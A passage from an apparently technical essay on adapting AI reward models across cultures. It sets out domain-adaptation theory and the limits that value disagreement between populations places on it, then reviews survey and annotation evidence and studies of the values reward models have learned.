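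To prove the bound, let *h\** be the model that achieves λ. On target pairs, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two models differ. The rate at which they differ on target pairs exceeds the rate on source pairs by at most half the divergence. On source pairs, they can differ only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h\**). Adding these terms gives the bound, because the source and target errors of *h\** sum to λ.

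If a model reproduces the source preferences perfectly and the populations disagree on a share *q* of the target pairs, its source error is 0 and its target error is *q*. By the bound, half the divergence plus λ must then be at least *q*. Adaptation can shrink the divergence by making English and Urdu look alike to the model, but λ then has to make up the difference, and it is at least *q* when the divergence is zero. A model that can still tell the languages apart could in principle favor independence in English and parental approval in Urdu, matching both populations' preferences. Once it can't distinguish the two versions of the marriage question, it must choose the same answer for both and be wrong for one population.

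Nobody can calculate λ without target labels, because one of its two terms is an error rate on those labels. Much of the theory has the same problem. About two-thirds of the learning bounds in Redko and colleagues' table contain a term that can't be estimated.

Ben-David and colleagues allowed the two labeling rules to differ, but they expected the difference "to be small." Their main example is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and adapted to a new user, which assumes that people generally agree about what spam is. That assumption is reasonable for spam and for parts of speech, another of their examples. They also warned that when λ is large, no model does well in both domains, and training on source data alone offers no hope of a good target model.

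A few hundred native labels would give a fairly precise estimate of how often the two populations disagree. If judges from both populations labeled the same 400 randomly chosen pairs and their majorities differed on 20% of them, the standard error of that estimate would be about 2 percentage points.

The bound only limits how high the target error can be, so a model could do much better than its guarantee even when λ is large. Showing that some error is unavoidable requires a lower bound.

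### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves such a limit. The paper examines which assumptions are enough for an algorithm to succeed with labeled source data and unlabeled target data. One theorem assumes that the inputs of the two domains are nearly indistinguishable and that covariate shift holds, but allows λ to be large. Under these conditions, for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a target labeling rule for which the algorithm will, at least half the time, do no better than guessing.

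Their construction places points at equal intervals along a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and all have the label 0, while the even-numbered points belong to the target and have unknown labels. As the spacing shrinks, simple models can hardly distinguish the two sets by position. The target rule could label every even-numbered point 1 or every one 0, and the algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts for an even-numbered point is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its error rates under the two rules sum to 1.

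Covariate shift holds under both rules, even the one that reverses the source labels, because no point belongs to both sets and so the labels never contradict each other. English and Urdu pairs don't overlap either. A single rule could favor independence in every English pair and parental approval in every Urdu pair, and this would formally count as covariate shift. The assumption rules this out only if we treat a pair and its translation as the same input. Assuming covariate shift therefore offers little protection, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that it can't replace either of the other two conditions they studied, similar inputs and a small λ.

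They also showed that adapting to target text can do harm. Suppose family questions are ordered from 0 to 1 by how deeply the parents are involved, and a model can only favor independence below some cutoff and approval above it. Source judges favor independence everywhere except in a narrow strip near the top, where they favor approval. The target population asks only about cases above that strip. Trained on all the source data, the model puts its cutoff at the bottom of the strip and so favors approval in every target case. Reweighting toward the target's questions moves the cutoff so that the model favors independence in those cases. If the target population shares the source's preferences, reweighting takes the model from completely wrong to completely right. If the target population prefers approval, reweighting does the reverse. The unlabeled questions are the same in both cases, so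 they can't be used to predict which will happen.

These are worst cases, and unlabeled text can still help apply a shared labeling rule to a new domain. Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when domains share one labeling rule, an algorithm without strong prior knowledge can need a number of examples that grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they also proved that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabeled target data, with no more labeled source examples than usual.

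### Two populations behind the same text

Reward models face a milder problem than the points on the line, since populations agree about many answers. The same reasoning still gives an exact limit. Recall that an algorithm without native labels must return the same model for two target populations with identical unlabeled text. Suppose their majorities disagree on a share *q* of the pairs. (If it uses random numbers, it returns each model with the same probability for both, and the argument applies to the average.)

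On each pair where the two populations disagree, the model's choice is wrong for exactly one of them. On the remaining pairs, it is right for both or wrong for both. Let *u* be the share of all pairs on which it is wrong for both. Its two error rates, *e*₁ and *e*₂, then satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 = q + 2u \;\ge\; q$$

The algorithm's error must be *q*/2 or more on at least one of the two populations. If *q* is 20%, it could have an error of 10% on both, or 0% on one and 20% on the other, but it couldn't get below 10% on both. A larger model or more unlabeled text can reduce *u*, but neither affects *q*.

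In practice, an algorithm that starts from source labels will not split the difference. Let *e_S* be the share of target pairs on which the model departs from the source population's preference, as a translated test with source labels would measure it. Let ε_T again be its error against the target's own preferences. On every contested pair, the model departs from one population or the other, so *q* can't exceed the two errors combined:

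$$\varepsilon_T \;\ge\; q - e_S$$

This floor rises as the model gets closer to the source. The same inequality gives a lower bound on the export rate *E*, the share of contested pairs on which the model follows the source. Even if every departure from the source falls on a contested pair, *E* is at least 1 − *e_S*/*q*. If a model scores 98% on a translated test where 20% of the pairs are contested, its export rate is at least 90%. If it scores 92% on a test where only 2% are contested, the formula gives no useful bound, because the model's errors could include every contested pair.

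For a worked example, take 100 pairs, 80 shared and 20 contested, and suppose the model follows the source equally often on both kinds.

| Fidelity to the source | Accuracy on 80 shared pairs | Accuracy on 20 contested pairs | Overall accuracy for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 74.0% |
| 98% | 98% | 2% | 78.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

When fidelity rises from 90% to 98%, the model gains 6.4 correct answers per 100 pairs on shared pairs and loses 1.6 on contested ones. Overall accuracy for the target population therefore rises by 4.8 points, while accuracy on contested pairs falls from 10% to 2%. A test with native labels would correctly show an average improvement. In general, if the populations disagree on a fraction *q* of pairs and fidelity is φ, overall accuracy is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)φ, which rises with fidelity whenever the populations agree on more than half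 of the pairs.

This supports transfer, since the average target user gains from a more faithful copy of the source's preferences. But accuracy stops rising at 80%, because the remaining 20 points are all pairs on which the target population disagrees with the source. Overall accuracy also counts every pair equally, though a user might care much more about advice on her marriage than about the layout of a summary.

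Equal fidelity on both kinds of pairs is an assumption. A model could instead improve on shared pairs and stay at 10% on contested ones, which would make its overall accuracy 80.4%. Whether training does this is an empirical question. The size of *q* is too, and surveys and annotation studies can help estimate it.

### How alignment can reverse the labels

Adaptation can fail even without a contested pair. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that methods like DIAL can go wrong when a single model could satisfy both domains. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are labeled 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are labeled 1. A rule that assigns 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is correct in both domains, so λ is zero.

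Suppose we align the two domains by moving the source one unit to the right and the target one unit to the left. Both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a critic trained to tell them apart can do no better than chance. But the inputs labeled 1 are in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A model that labels every source input correctly will therefore get every target input wrong, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

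A different alignment would have worked. If we flip the target as we move it, sending each *x* to 2 − *x*, its inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its labels now match the source's. Both alignments give the critic the same distributions and allow perfect accuracy on the source, so only target labels could show which is correct. Wu and Choudhury's worry that DIAL might learn "not the fruit" instead of "odd one out" is an example of the same ambiguity.

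Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced λ with a term for the difference between the two labeling rules. In their version, target error is at most the source error, plus a divergence between the inputs, plus

$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{S}\,|f_S - f_T|,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\,|f_S - f_T|\big\}$$

where *f_S* and *f_T* are the two populations' rules and the averages run over source and target inputs. If both populations judge the same translated pairs, and each pair has a definite majority label, this term is simply *q*. It vanishes under covariate shift. Otherwise, matching the inputs and fitting the source are not enough for a guarantee.

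They also proved a lower limit on the combined error of any method that aligns representations. It applies when the labels have different proportions in the two domains, for instance when one set of digits contains many more ones. They trained a standard alignment method on four transfers between datasets of handwritten and street-sign-style digits. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline came from forcing together domains with different mixes of digits, not from disagreement about labels, since a seven is labeled a seven in every dataset.

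That lower limit does not constrain preference pairs in random order, because their label proportions are equal, but other proportions can differ. If 80% of English answers stress independence and only 40% of Urdu answers do, a method that makes the two sets match exactly must put some Urdu answers about approval among English answers about independence. This could cause errors even on shared pairs. Longer training and closer alignment therefore do not guarantee a better reward model, and source accuracy does not reveal the decline.

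### The theorem behind DIAL

Wu and Choudhury give a theorem to explain why DIAL should work. It measures error softly. On a pair where the reward model *r* gives the true winner a lead of *m*, the error is σ(−*m*), which is small for a large lead and close to 1 if the model confidently picks the loser. Their result is

$$\varepsilon_T(r, f) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(r, f) + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

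*K* limits how steeply the reward can change from one text to another, and *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance between source and target text. The right side has no λ term. Its two terms correspond to DIAL's two training goals, accuracy on source preferences and similar representations of source and target text.

The third term is missing because the theorem uses a single function *f*, which Wu and Choudhury call the true reward function, to determine the winners in both domains. The theorem therefore assumes that the two populations don't disagree. If the target population has its own reward function, the bound needs a third term again. Each contested pair can add at most 1 to the soft error, so if the theorem holds for the source's preferences, the target's error is at most the right-hand side plus *q*. On contested pairs, soft error for the target population also rises with the model's confidence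 in the source's answer. If the model favors that answer by 1, the error is 0.73. If adaptation raises that lead to 3, the error becomes 0.95.

One function could cover both populations, since *f* sees the prompt and could rank the answers differently in English and Urdu, but then the inequality can fail. Suppose the English and Urdu versions of the marriage question are 0.01 apart, the two answers are 1 apart, and the model gives the independence answer a lead of 6 in both languages. *K* is then 6, and the right-hand side is about 0.0025 + 0.03, or 3%. If *f* favors independence in English and approval in Urdu, the target error is above 99%. The proof misses this case because it treats the error as a smooth function of the text, which requires similar texts to have the same winner. A contested pair and its translation have different winners.

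Earlier work on the same kind of alignment was more cautious. DIAL's alignment step follows a 2018 method called WDGRL, and Redko and colleagues list the corresponding bound among those with a term that can't be estimated. DIAL's measured gains don't depend on the theorem, and in its test on translated Reddit preferences, *q* was zero by construction.

### Scattered errors and coherent ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains how self-training can correct mistakes, even though a model that learns from its own labels seems to gain no information. Two inputs are neighbors if small changes, such as a slight rewording, can make them overlap. Suppose a first model gives a wrong pseudo-label to an input whose neighbors mostly have correct ones. A second model is trained to match the pseudo-labels and to treat neighbors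 alike. It can't do both perfectly, and it minimizes its training loss by giving the input the correct label that most of its neighbors have.

Their theorem makes this precise for inputs that each have one true label. It requires wrong pseudo-labels to make up less than a third of every class. It also requires expansion: any set of inputs no larger than that wrong share must have a neighborhood, within its own class, more than three times its size. Let *c* be the guaranteed growth factor, capped at one divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class, and let μ be the small share of inputs that lie close to a different class. The second model's error is then at most

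$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{pseudo-labels}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, *c* is 10, and μ is negligible, the error falls to about 2.2%. If *c* is 5, it falls only to 5%, and as *c* approaches 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

Whether a label is correct depends on whose preferences define the truth. If the source population defines it for the 100 pairs, the model starts with 90% fidelity, and its departures from the source are scattered. With *c* at 10, the theorem predicts that self-training will raise fidelity to about 97.8%, almost exactly the change in the example. The errors it removes include the labels on two contested pairs that happened to match the target population's preferences.

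If the target population defines the truth instead, 26 of the 100 pseudo-labels are wrong. That is less than a third, so the error count alone doesn't rule out applying the theorem. But 18 of the 26 errors are among the 20 contested pairs. If those pairs are mostly family advice, and their neighbors are mostly other family advice, the 18 mislabeled pairs have only two correctly labeled neighbors between them. Their neighborhood is then about 1.1 times their own size, and the theorem requires it to be more than three times. Because the wrong labels are clustered together, there is no correct majority nearby to fix them. A model that treats neighbors alike would more likely change the two correct labels to match the other 18. Wei and colleagues warn that a student model "could amplify these mistakes."

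Contested pairs may not cluster so neatly. If they are scattered among shared pairs with similar content, those neighbors might correct some of them. Such scattering seems unlikely where disagreement follows a general value such as respect for parents, since the same value would affect many related questions.

The theorem also does not explain much of what happens in practice. Its training objective rewards consistency between neighbors, but He and colleagues' procedure has no such term. PairRM improved greatly on safety pairs from an initial error rate of about 60%, far above the one-third limit, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for improvement but not necessary.

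### When text reveals what its writers prefer

The limit of *q* applies only to populations that produce identical text. Populations that disagree about marriage probably produce different text, and an algorithm could in principle use the difference to tell them apart.

A small calculation shows how quickly such evidence could accumulate. Suppose that where most people prefer the answer about parental approval, 70% of advice columns recommend approval, and that where most prefer independence, 40% do. An analyst finds 20 independent Urdu columns, 14 of which recommend approval. The evidence favors the first hypothesis by a factor of

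$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^{14}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.6}\right)^{6} \approx 39$$

Twenty columns would be enough to make a fairly confident guess, without a single preference label.

The conclusion depends entirely on the 70% and 40%, though, and they come from an assumption about how writing tracks endorsement. If 70% of the columns editors print express approval whatever their readers think, the factor is 1, and a million columns would be no more informative than 20. The link could also run the other way, with columnists urging people to respect their parents because readers have stopped doing so. And the people who write may differ from those who will use the chatbot, for example in age or education. An analyst could check the link in populations that have both text and labels and then assume that it holds in a new one, which may well be a better assumption than that everyone shares the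 source's preferences.

The methods in use are also poorly suited to finding such evidence. If Urdu answers stress approval more often than English ones, that difference is a clue to what Urdu speakers prefer. DIAL's critic uses the difference to tell the languages apart, and training is designed to remove it. Self-training leaves the text intact but labels it with the source-trained model. Neither method infers preferences from how often people recommend something.

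Continued training on target-language text might do better, because a language model learns what people tend to write. Wu and Choudhury tested a version of this as a baseline by training a reward model to also predict the words in the target data. Across the three forums and three languages, it averaged about 62%, the same as the model trained only on English preferences. But the target text was machine-translated Reddit posts, which contain no evidence of Korean, Thai or Chinese norms. Training on text that the target population wrote is a fairer test, and experiments on how values change in training are more directly relevant to it.

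Much of the unlabeled text in reward-model adaptation, such as Yang and colleagues' Russian data, consists of translated prompts and a model's answers. Once we know the model and the prompts, its sampled answers tell us nothing more about what Russian speakers prefer, however many it writes:

$$P(\text{preferences} \mid \text{model, prompts, answers}) = P(\text{preferences} \mid \text{model, prompts})$$

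The model may have learned some Russian norms from Russian text in its original training. Its answers can reveal those norms but can't add to them. Prompts from real Russian users would be new evidence, at least about what people ask. A record of which answers those users chose to keep would also be new evidence, but it would amount to a native label.

Model-written answers can still be useful for other purposes. In another experiment, Wu and Choudhury trained a chatbot on 227 prompts that tested whether it could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each round of training, they used DIAL to adapt the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers. The chatbot improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model. The wording of the answers kept changing during training, but the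 benchmark specified in advance which requests the chatbot should refuse.

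## Survey and annotation evidence on how far populations differ

An adapted reward model's unavoidable error depends on *q*, the share of pairs on which the source and target majorities prefer different answers. None of the large surveys and preference datasets reports *q* directly. The nearest evidence is surveys of people's values and datasets in which people in several countries rated AI answers or chose between them. The surveys have much better samples, but the datasets are closer to what a reward model learns.

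### How the World Values Survey works

The World Values Survey (WVS) has surveyed people in more than 120 societies about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to continue through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page, but the data files the WVS lists for download end with wave 7, from 2017 to 2022.

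In each country, a research team draws a random sample of adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The effective sample must be at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. With 1,200 people, a national percentage has a margin of error of at most about 3 points. Interviewers usually question people face to face, but respondents in the United States, Canada and a few other countries mostly answered online, by mail or by telephone. Each team translates the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

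The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used factor analysis to find which answers tend to go together, and found two main dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this second dimension as how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

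The problem of the woman whose parents oppose her marriage involves both dimensions. Advice to wait for her parents' blessing is closer to the traditional and survival ends, and advice that the decision is hers is closer to the secular and self-expressive ends. Countries' relative positions have changed little since the early 1980s, even as richer and better-educated generations have become more secular and self-expressive. The WVS association calls this shift an "emancipatory moral progression," a judgment about which end of the scale is better. The map is useful for locating a population's values whether or not one shares that judgment.

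### Where countries agree and disagree

King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries using wave 7 of the World Values Survey and, for several European countries, the closely related European Values Study. Respondents rated actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the researchers counted ratings of 8 to 10 as "justifiable."

| Share of adults | Nigeria | Indonesia | South Korea | Brazil | Japan | United States | United Kingdom | Sweden |
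|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 2% | 2% | 3% | 26% | 44% | 44% | 65% | 81% |
| Gay couples are as good parents as others | 9% | 9% | 23% | 52% | 44% | 53% | 67% | 75% |
| Abortion is justifiable | 2% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 24% | 47% | 74% |

Values differ greatly between countries, including within the West. On abortion, the United States lies between Nigeria and Sweden, 22 points from Nigeria and 50 points from Sweden. A reward model that learned from American judges could export American values to both countries, erring in opposite directions.

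Family is the best-known topic on which populations nearly agree. Our World in Data's *Family is very important to people around the world* reports that in all but six of the countries surveyed, more than 80% of people call family very important. Czechia is slightly below 80%, with 950 of 1,200 respondents (79%) in the unweighted World Values Survey (2023) counts. Northern Ireland is at 94% in the World Values Survey (2024) counts.

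But someone who calls family very important could give the woman either piece of advice. One respondent may mean that parents deserve a say in her marriage, and another that loving parents should accept her choice. So populations that answer a survey question almost identically may still disagree about which response in a preference pair is better.

A large gap between two countries doesn't guarantee a contested pair, because the majorities have to be on opposite sides. Only 44% of Americans gave homosexuality a rating of 8 or more, but the rest include people who chose the middle of the scale, so this figure alone doesn't show which way most Americans lean. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Brazil, 26% called homosexuality justifiable, but twice as many said that gay couples are as good parents as other couples. In Poland, 22% called homosexuality justifiable, but only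 12% said that gay couples are as good parents. Someone who used the first question to predict what most Brazilian judges would choose in a pair about gay parents could easily get it wrong.

### Limits of national averages

A national percentage can hide gaps as large as those between countries. In the United Kingdom, 66% of people aged 18 to 24 told interviewers that casual sex was justifiable, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. That 47-point gap is wider than the 40-point gap between the UK as a whole and South Korea. Religious and nonreligious Britons differ by 19 points on homosexuality. Native labels from British students would therefore be a poor guide to the values of British pensioners.

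Opinions also change faster than datasets are updated. The share of people in Great Britain who consider homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022. Because wave 7 fieldwork took several years, the American figure is from 2017 and the British one from 2022, so part of the difference between them may be due to timing.

Answers may also mean different things in different places. In a separate article on friendship, Our World in Data (2024) notes that 17% of people in Peru and 12% in Myanmar call friends very important, and warns that people in some countries may be quicker to use that phrase than in others. A Russian review article, *World Values Survey*, likewise attributes problems of comparison to cultures' different interpretations of the same values. The way people respond may also matter, since a Nigerian answering a stranger at the door may be more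 guarded about sexuality than an American filling in a web form. These effects could shift a percentage by an unknown amount, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2% and 81%.

The most serious limit for estimating *q* also applies to the Pew figures on marriage, because respondents stated a principle and did not compare two chatbot replies. Researchers have to show people both replies to learn how often values determine which one they choose.

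### PRISM and disagreement over AI answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations, ideally two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

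Participants in the survey agreed more about the importance of a chatbot's quality than about whether it should reflect their values. On average, they rated the importance of being factual, fluent and helpful between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of reflecting their values at 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Some people consider shared values essential, others hardly care, and many are in between.

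People from different backgrounds mostly brought up similar subjects. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what people asked about. Of the coefficients, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans. But 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, seven religious and seven nonreligious people all asked whether God exists. Across such clusters, people's ratings still differed when their prompts were the same.

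Model rankings also varied with who was rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven in Asia. These shifts are suggestive, but the regional samples were small, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people could reorder the top ten. A model's rank also reflects much more than its values. Participants scored longer replies higher, and scored refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lower.

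Within a single country, no model pleased everyone. In the representative American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving the top rating when shown with three others, compared with 25% for a random pick. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for the whole population. Compared with a representative group's choice, an all-white group's choice tended to get a higher average rating from the whole population but a lower one from nonwhite people.

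PRISM can't be used to estimate *q*, because participants wrote their own prompts and different populations hardly ever judged the same pair of answers. The instructions also steered people toward values and controversy, so the contested share would probably be higher in these conversations than in everyday use. On the other hand, all participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated, so the people who differ most from the usual source population were the least likely to take part.

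### The same prompts in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* comes closer to the needed comparison. Its survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a wedding toast. For each prompt, researchers at Meta prepared one answer from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. About 70% of these sets varied along one of the two WVS dimensions. The researchers added the default answer of Meta's language model Llama 3.3, and professional translators prepared versions for France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov had 3,000 adults in each of those countries and the United States pick their favorite of the four answers for 20 prompts.

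The researchers scored each person on both dimensions by averaging their choices. In all five countries, most scores were near the middle, with many people toward each extreme. The distributions were similar across countries, and the researchers concluded that the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these prompts. They suggest this may be because the prompts covered everyday, nonpolitical subjects. An Italian and an Indian who disagree about divorce may still want the same kind of help with a travel blog headline.

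This is the best evidence that contested pairs are rare in ordinary chatbot use, but two features of the analysis weaken it. First, the main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The similar distributions therefore rest on only 39% of the American choices and 65% of the Indian ones. Because the default answer was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, the analysis left out many choices of that kind, probably more in the United States than in India. Second, averaging over prompts could hide further differences. If Brazilians favored the traditional answer on one prompt and the secular one on another, and the French did the opposite, both countries would have the same average score despite disagreeing on both prompts.

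The default answer's popularity clearly varied between countries, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their values differ. Half of the Indian participants read the answers in Hindi, where the translated default may have sounded less natural, and the default may have been written in a style that Americans were used to.

The study also compared people with 21 language models, which answered the same prompts in their own words. GPT-4o judged where each answer fell on the two dimensions. It had matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expressive quarter of the map. On at least one dimension, 59% of people made choices that were more traditional or survival-oriented than the typical output of any model. The models' scores varied somewhat more in French, Italian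 and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

The human scores again exclude choices of the default, which was by far the most popular option among Americans. People can also prefer a helpful reply even if its values differ slightly from their own. The 41% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers.

The narrow range of answers directly affects *q*. Preference datasets usually contain several answers that a model wrote independently to the same prompt. When the researchers drew four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed survival values. If all four answers tell the woman to follow her heart, judges in Lahore and Los Angeles can disagree only about which one says it best. Ordinary datasets may therefore contain few contested pairs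 even if populations disagree a great deal, and they teach models little about the values on which those populations differ. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values," the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

### Who labels the large multilingual datasets

The same project used this technique to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose according to their own opinions and explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its answers, so researchers can examine disagreement over the same material.

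The annotators are much less representative than the YouGov sample. They had to know some English because they received instructions and wrote their explanations in it. Of those in India, 69% were men and 74% were between 18 and 34. The project also released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education, which was too hard to match. The subject matter also makes agreement more likely, because Llama wrote the shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise these topics in their own prompts, but other annotators did not then judge the same answers.

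NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 labeled pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Only 8,063 of the pairs are in languages other than English, and 30% of those are in Chinese. A translation company recruited the annotators for the non-English pairs for their fluency, which doesn't by itself show where they live or whose values they share. The guidelines also partly defined which reply counted as better, for example by telling annotators to penalize replies in the wrong language.

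Wang and colleagues then removed much of the disagreement. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They reasoned that such a gap meant the task was too subjective or someone had missed something important. The filter makes sense for a dataset about quality, where an outlying score is often a mistake.

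On the marriage question, the filter would remove the pair from the dataset if three people gave scores of 2, 2 and −2. If five people gave 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, it would delete the two negative scores and record the second reply as clearly better, making a three-to-two split look like a consensus. The published agreement for the multilingual pairs is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.857, but it describes only the scores that remained after this filtering, so it isn't evidence that speakers of these languages agree.

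### How large the contested share might be

Those who expect a small *q* can point out that most requests have little to do with religion or family, and that PRISM's participants largely agreed that accuracy and fluency are important. Even the prompt about talking to one's mother could produce two replies that differ only in clarity. When values are relevant, judges may put usefulness first, as many Americans seem to have done when they chose the default answer.

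People who expect a large *q* can cite survey gaps of more than 70 points between some countries on abortion, divorce and homosexuality. Such disagreement can look rare in datasets that leave out these topics, offer similar answers or exclude split votes. People who expect a large *q* and people who expect a small one may both be right about different uses of a chatbot. *q* could be near zero for a coding assistant and large for a service that gives family advice.

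A rough calculation shows how much depends on the material. Let *s* be the share of prompts that raise a question of values, *d* the share of those for which the two answers take different sides, and *c* the share of these on which the two majorities are opposed. If all other pairs are shared, then

$$q = s \times d \times c$$

The examples below use 15% and 60% for *d*, which are the shares of answer sets that contained a traditional answer. These figures are only stand-ins because they describe sets of four answers rather than pairs. The values of *s* and *c* are assumptions.

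| Setting | *s* | *d* | *c* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, ordinary model answers | 10% | 15% | 50% | 0.75% |
| General chat, deliberately varied answers | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| Family advice, ordinary model answers | 100% | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Family advice, deliberately varied answers | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

When the answers take different sides, the populations disagree equally often in every row, yet *q* varies by a factor of 40. The surveys and datasets don't support any particular range for *q*, and a single figure for "Americans and Pakistanis" would mean little without a description of the prompts and answers.

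Even a correct *q* would not measure how much the populations differ. If 52% of one population and 48% of the other prefer answer A, the pair is contested, but switching to B would please only four more people per hundred in the second population. If 95% and 55% prefer A, the pair is shared despite the 40-point gap. The YouGov results suggest that close splits may be common, so any report of *q* should include the size of each majority.

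Any study that measures *q* also needs enough judges per pair to identify each population's majority. Suppose 60% of each population prefers answer A. With ten judges from each, the two panels will have opposite majorities about 21% of the time by chance, and at least one panel will tie another 36% of the time. Such a study could find many contested pairs where there were none. With 101 judges from each population, the false disagreements fall to about 4%.

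## Tests of the values held by existing reward models

To find out which preferences a reward model has learned, researchers give it answers that express different values and compare the scores. Several studies using this method have found leanings, often toward secular or American views. The leanings vary between models, and some come from a model's pretraining text rather than from the judges who labeled its preference pairs.

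### Starling's ranking of countries

In an early study of this kind, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit whose answer is a country, such as which country has the best flag. They wrote a template answer to each question, filled in each of 181 countries, and scored the results with Starling 7B, an open reward model. They ranked the countries by score, reversing the order for questions about something bad, and averaged the ranks. The United States ranked above every other country except Morocco.

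Starling's ranking closely matched American opinion. For the roughly 20 countries that Gallup had asked US adults about, the rank correlation was 0.93 with its 2017 poll and 0.85 with its 2023 poll. But Ryan and colleagues compared the ranking only with American polls. People in many countries would probably rank Canada and Japan near the top and North Korea near the bottom, so some of the match may reflect views that are also common outside the United States. GPT-4, rather than American judges, labeled Starling's training data.

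The bias also doesn't seem to have reached the language model that developers trained with the Starling reward model. Ryan and colleagues ranked countries again by the probability the language model assigned to each answer. The new ranking was very different from the reward model's and close to those of other models built on the same base, Mistral 7B. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries hardly came up during training, so the reward model had no chance to influence the answers. By the same reasoning, a reward model's preferences about marriage would most affect a chatbot trained on requests for family advice.

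In a separate experiment, Ryan and colleagues measured how alignment, the tuning that turns a base language model into a chatbot, affected its answers to opinion questions. They took 245 questions from international surveys and compared the answers from each of seven countries with the probabilities the model gave to the same options. The table shows how many percentage points more similar Meta's Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries.

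| Compared with | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots tested moved in the same direction. The United States gained no significant advantage over Germany or Australia. These shifts are small, and for Llama 2 they combine the effects of two training stages, because Meta did not release the intermediate model. The reward model may therefore account for only part of the change. English-focused alignment also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, so a model can gain skill in a language while moving away from the opinions of people who speak it.

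### What translated benchmarks leave out

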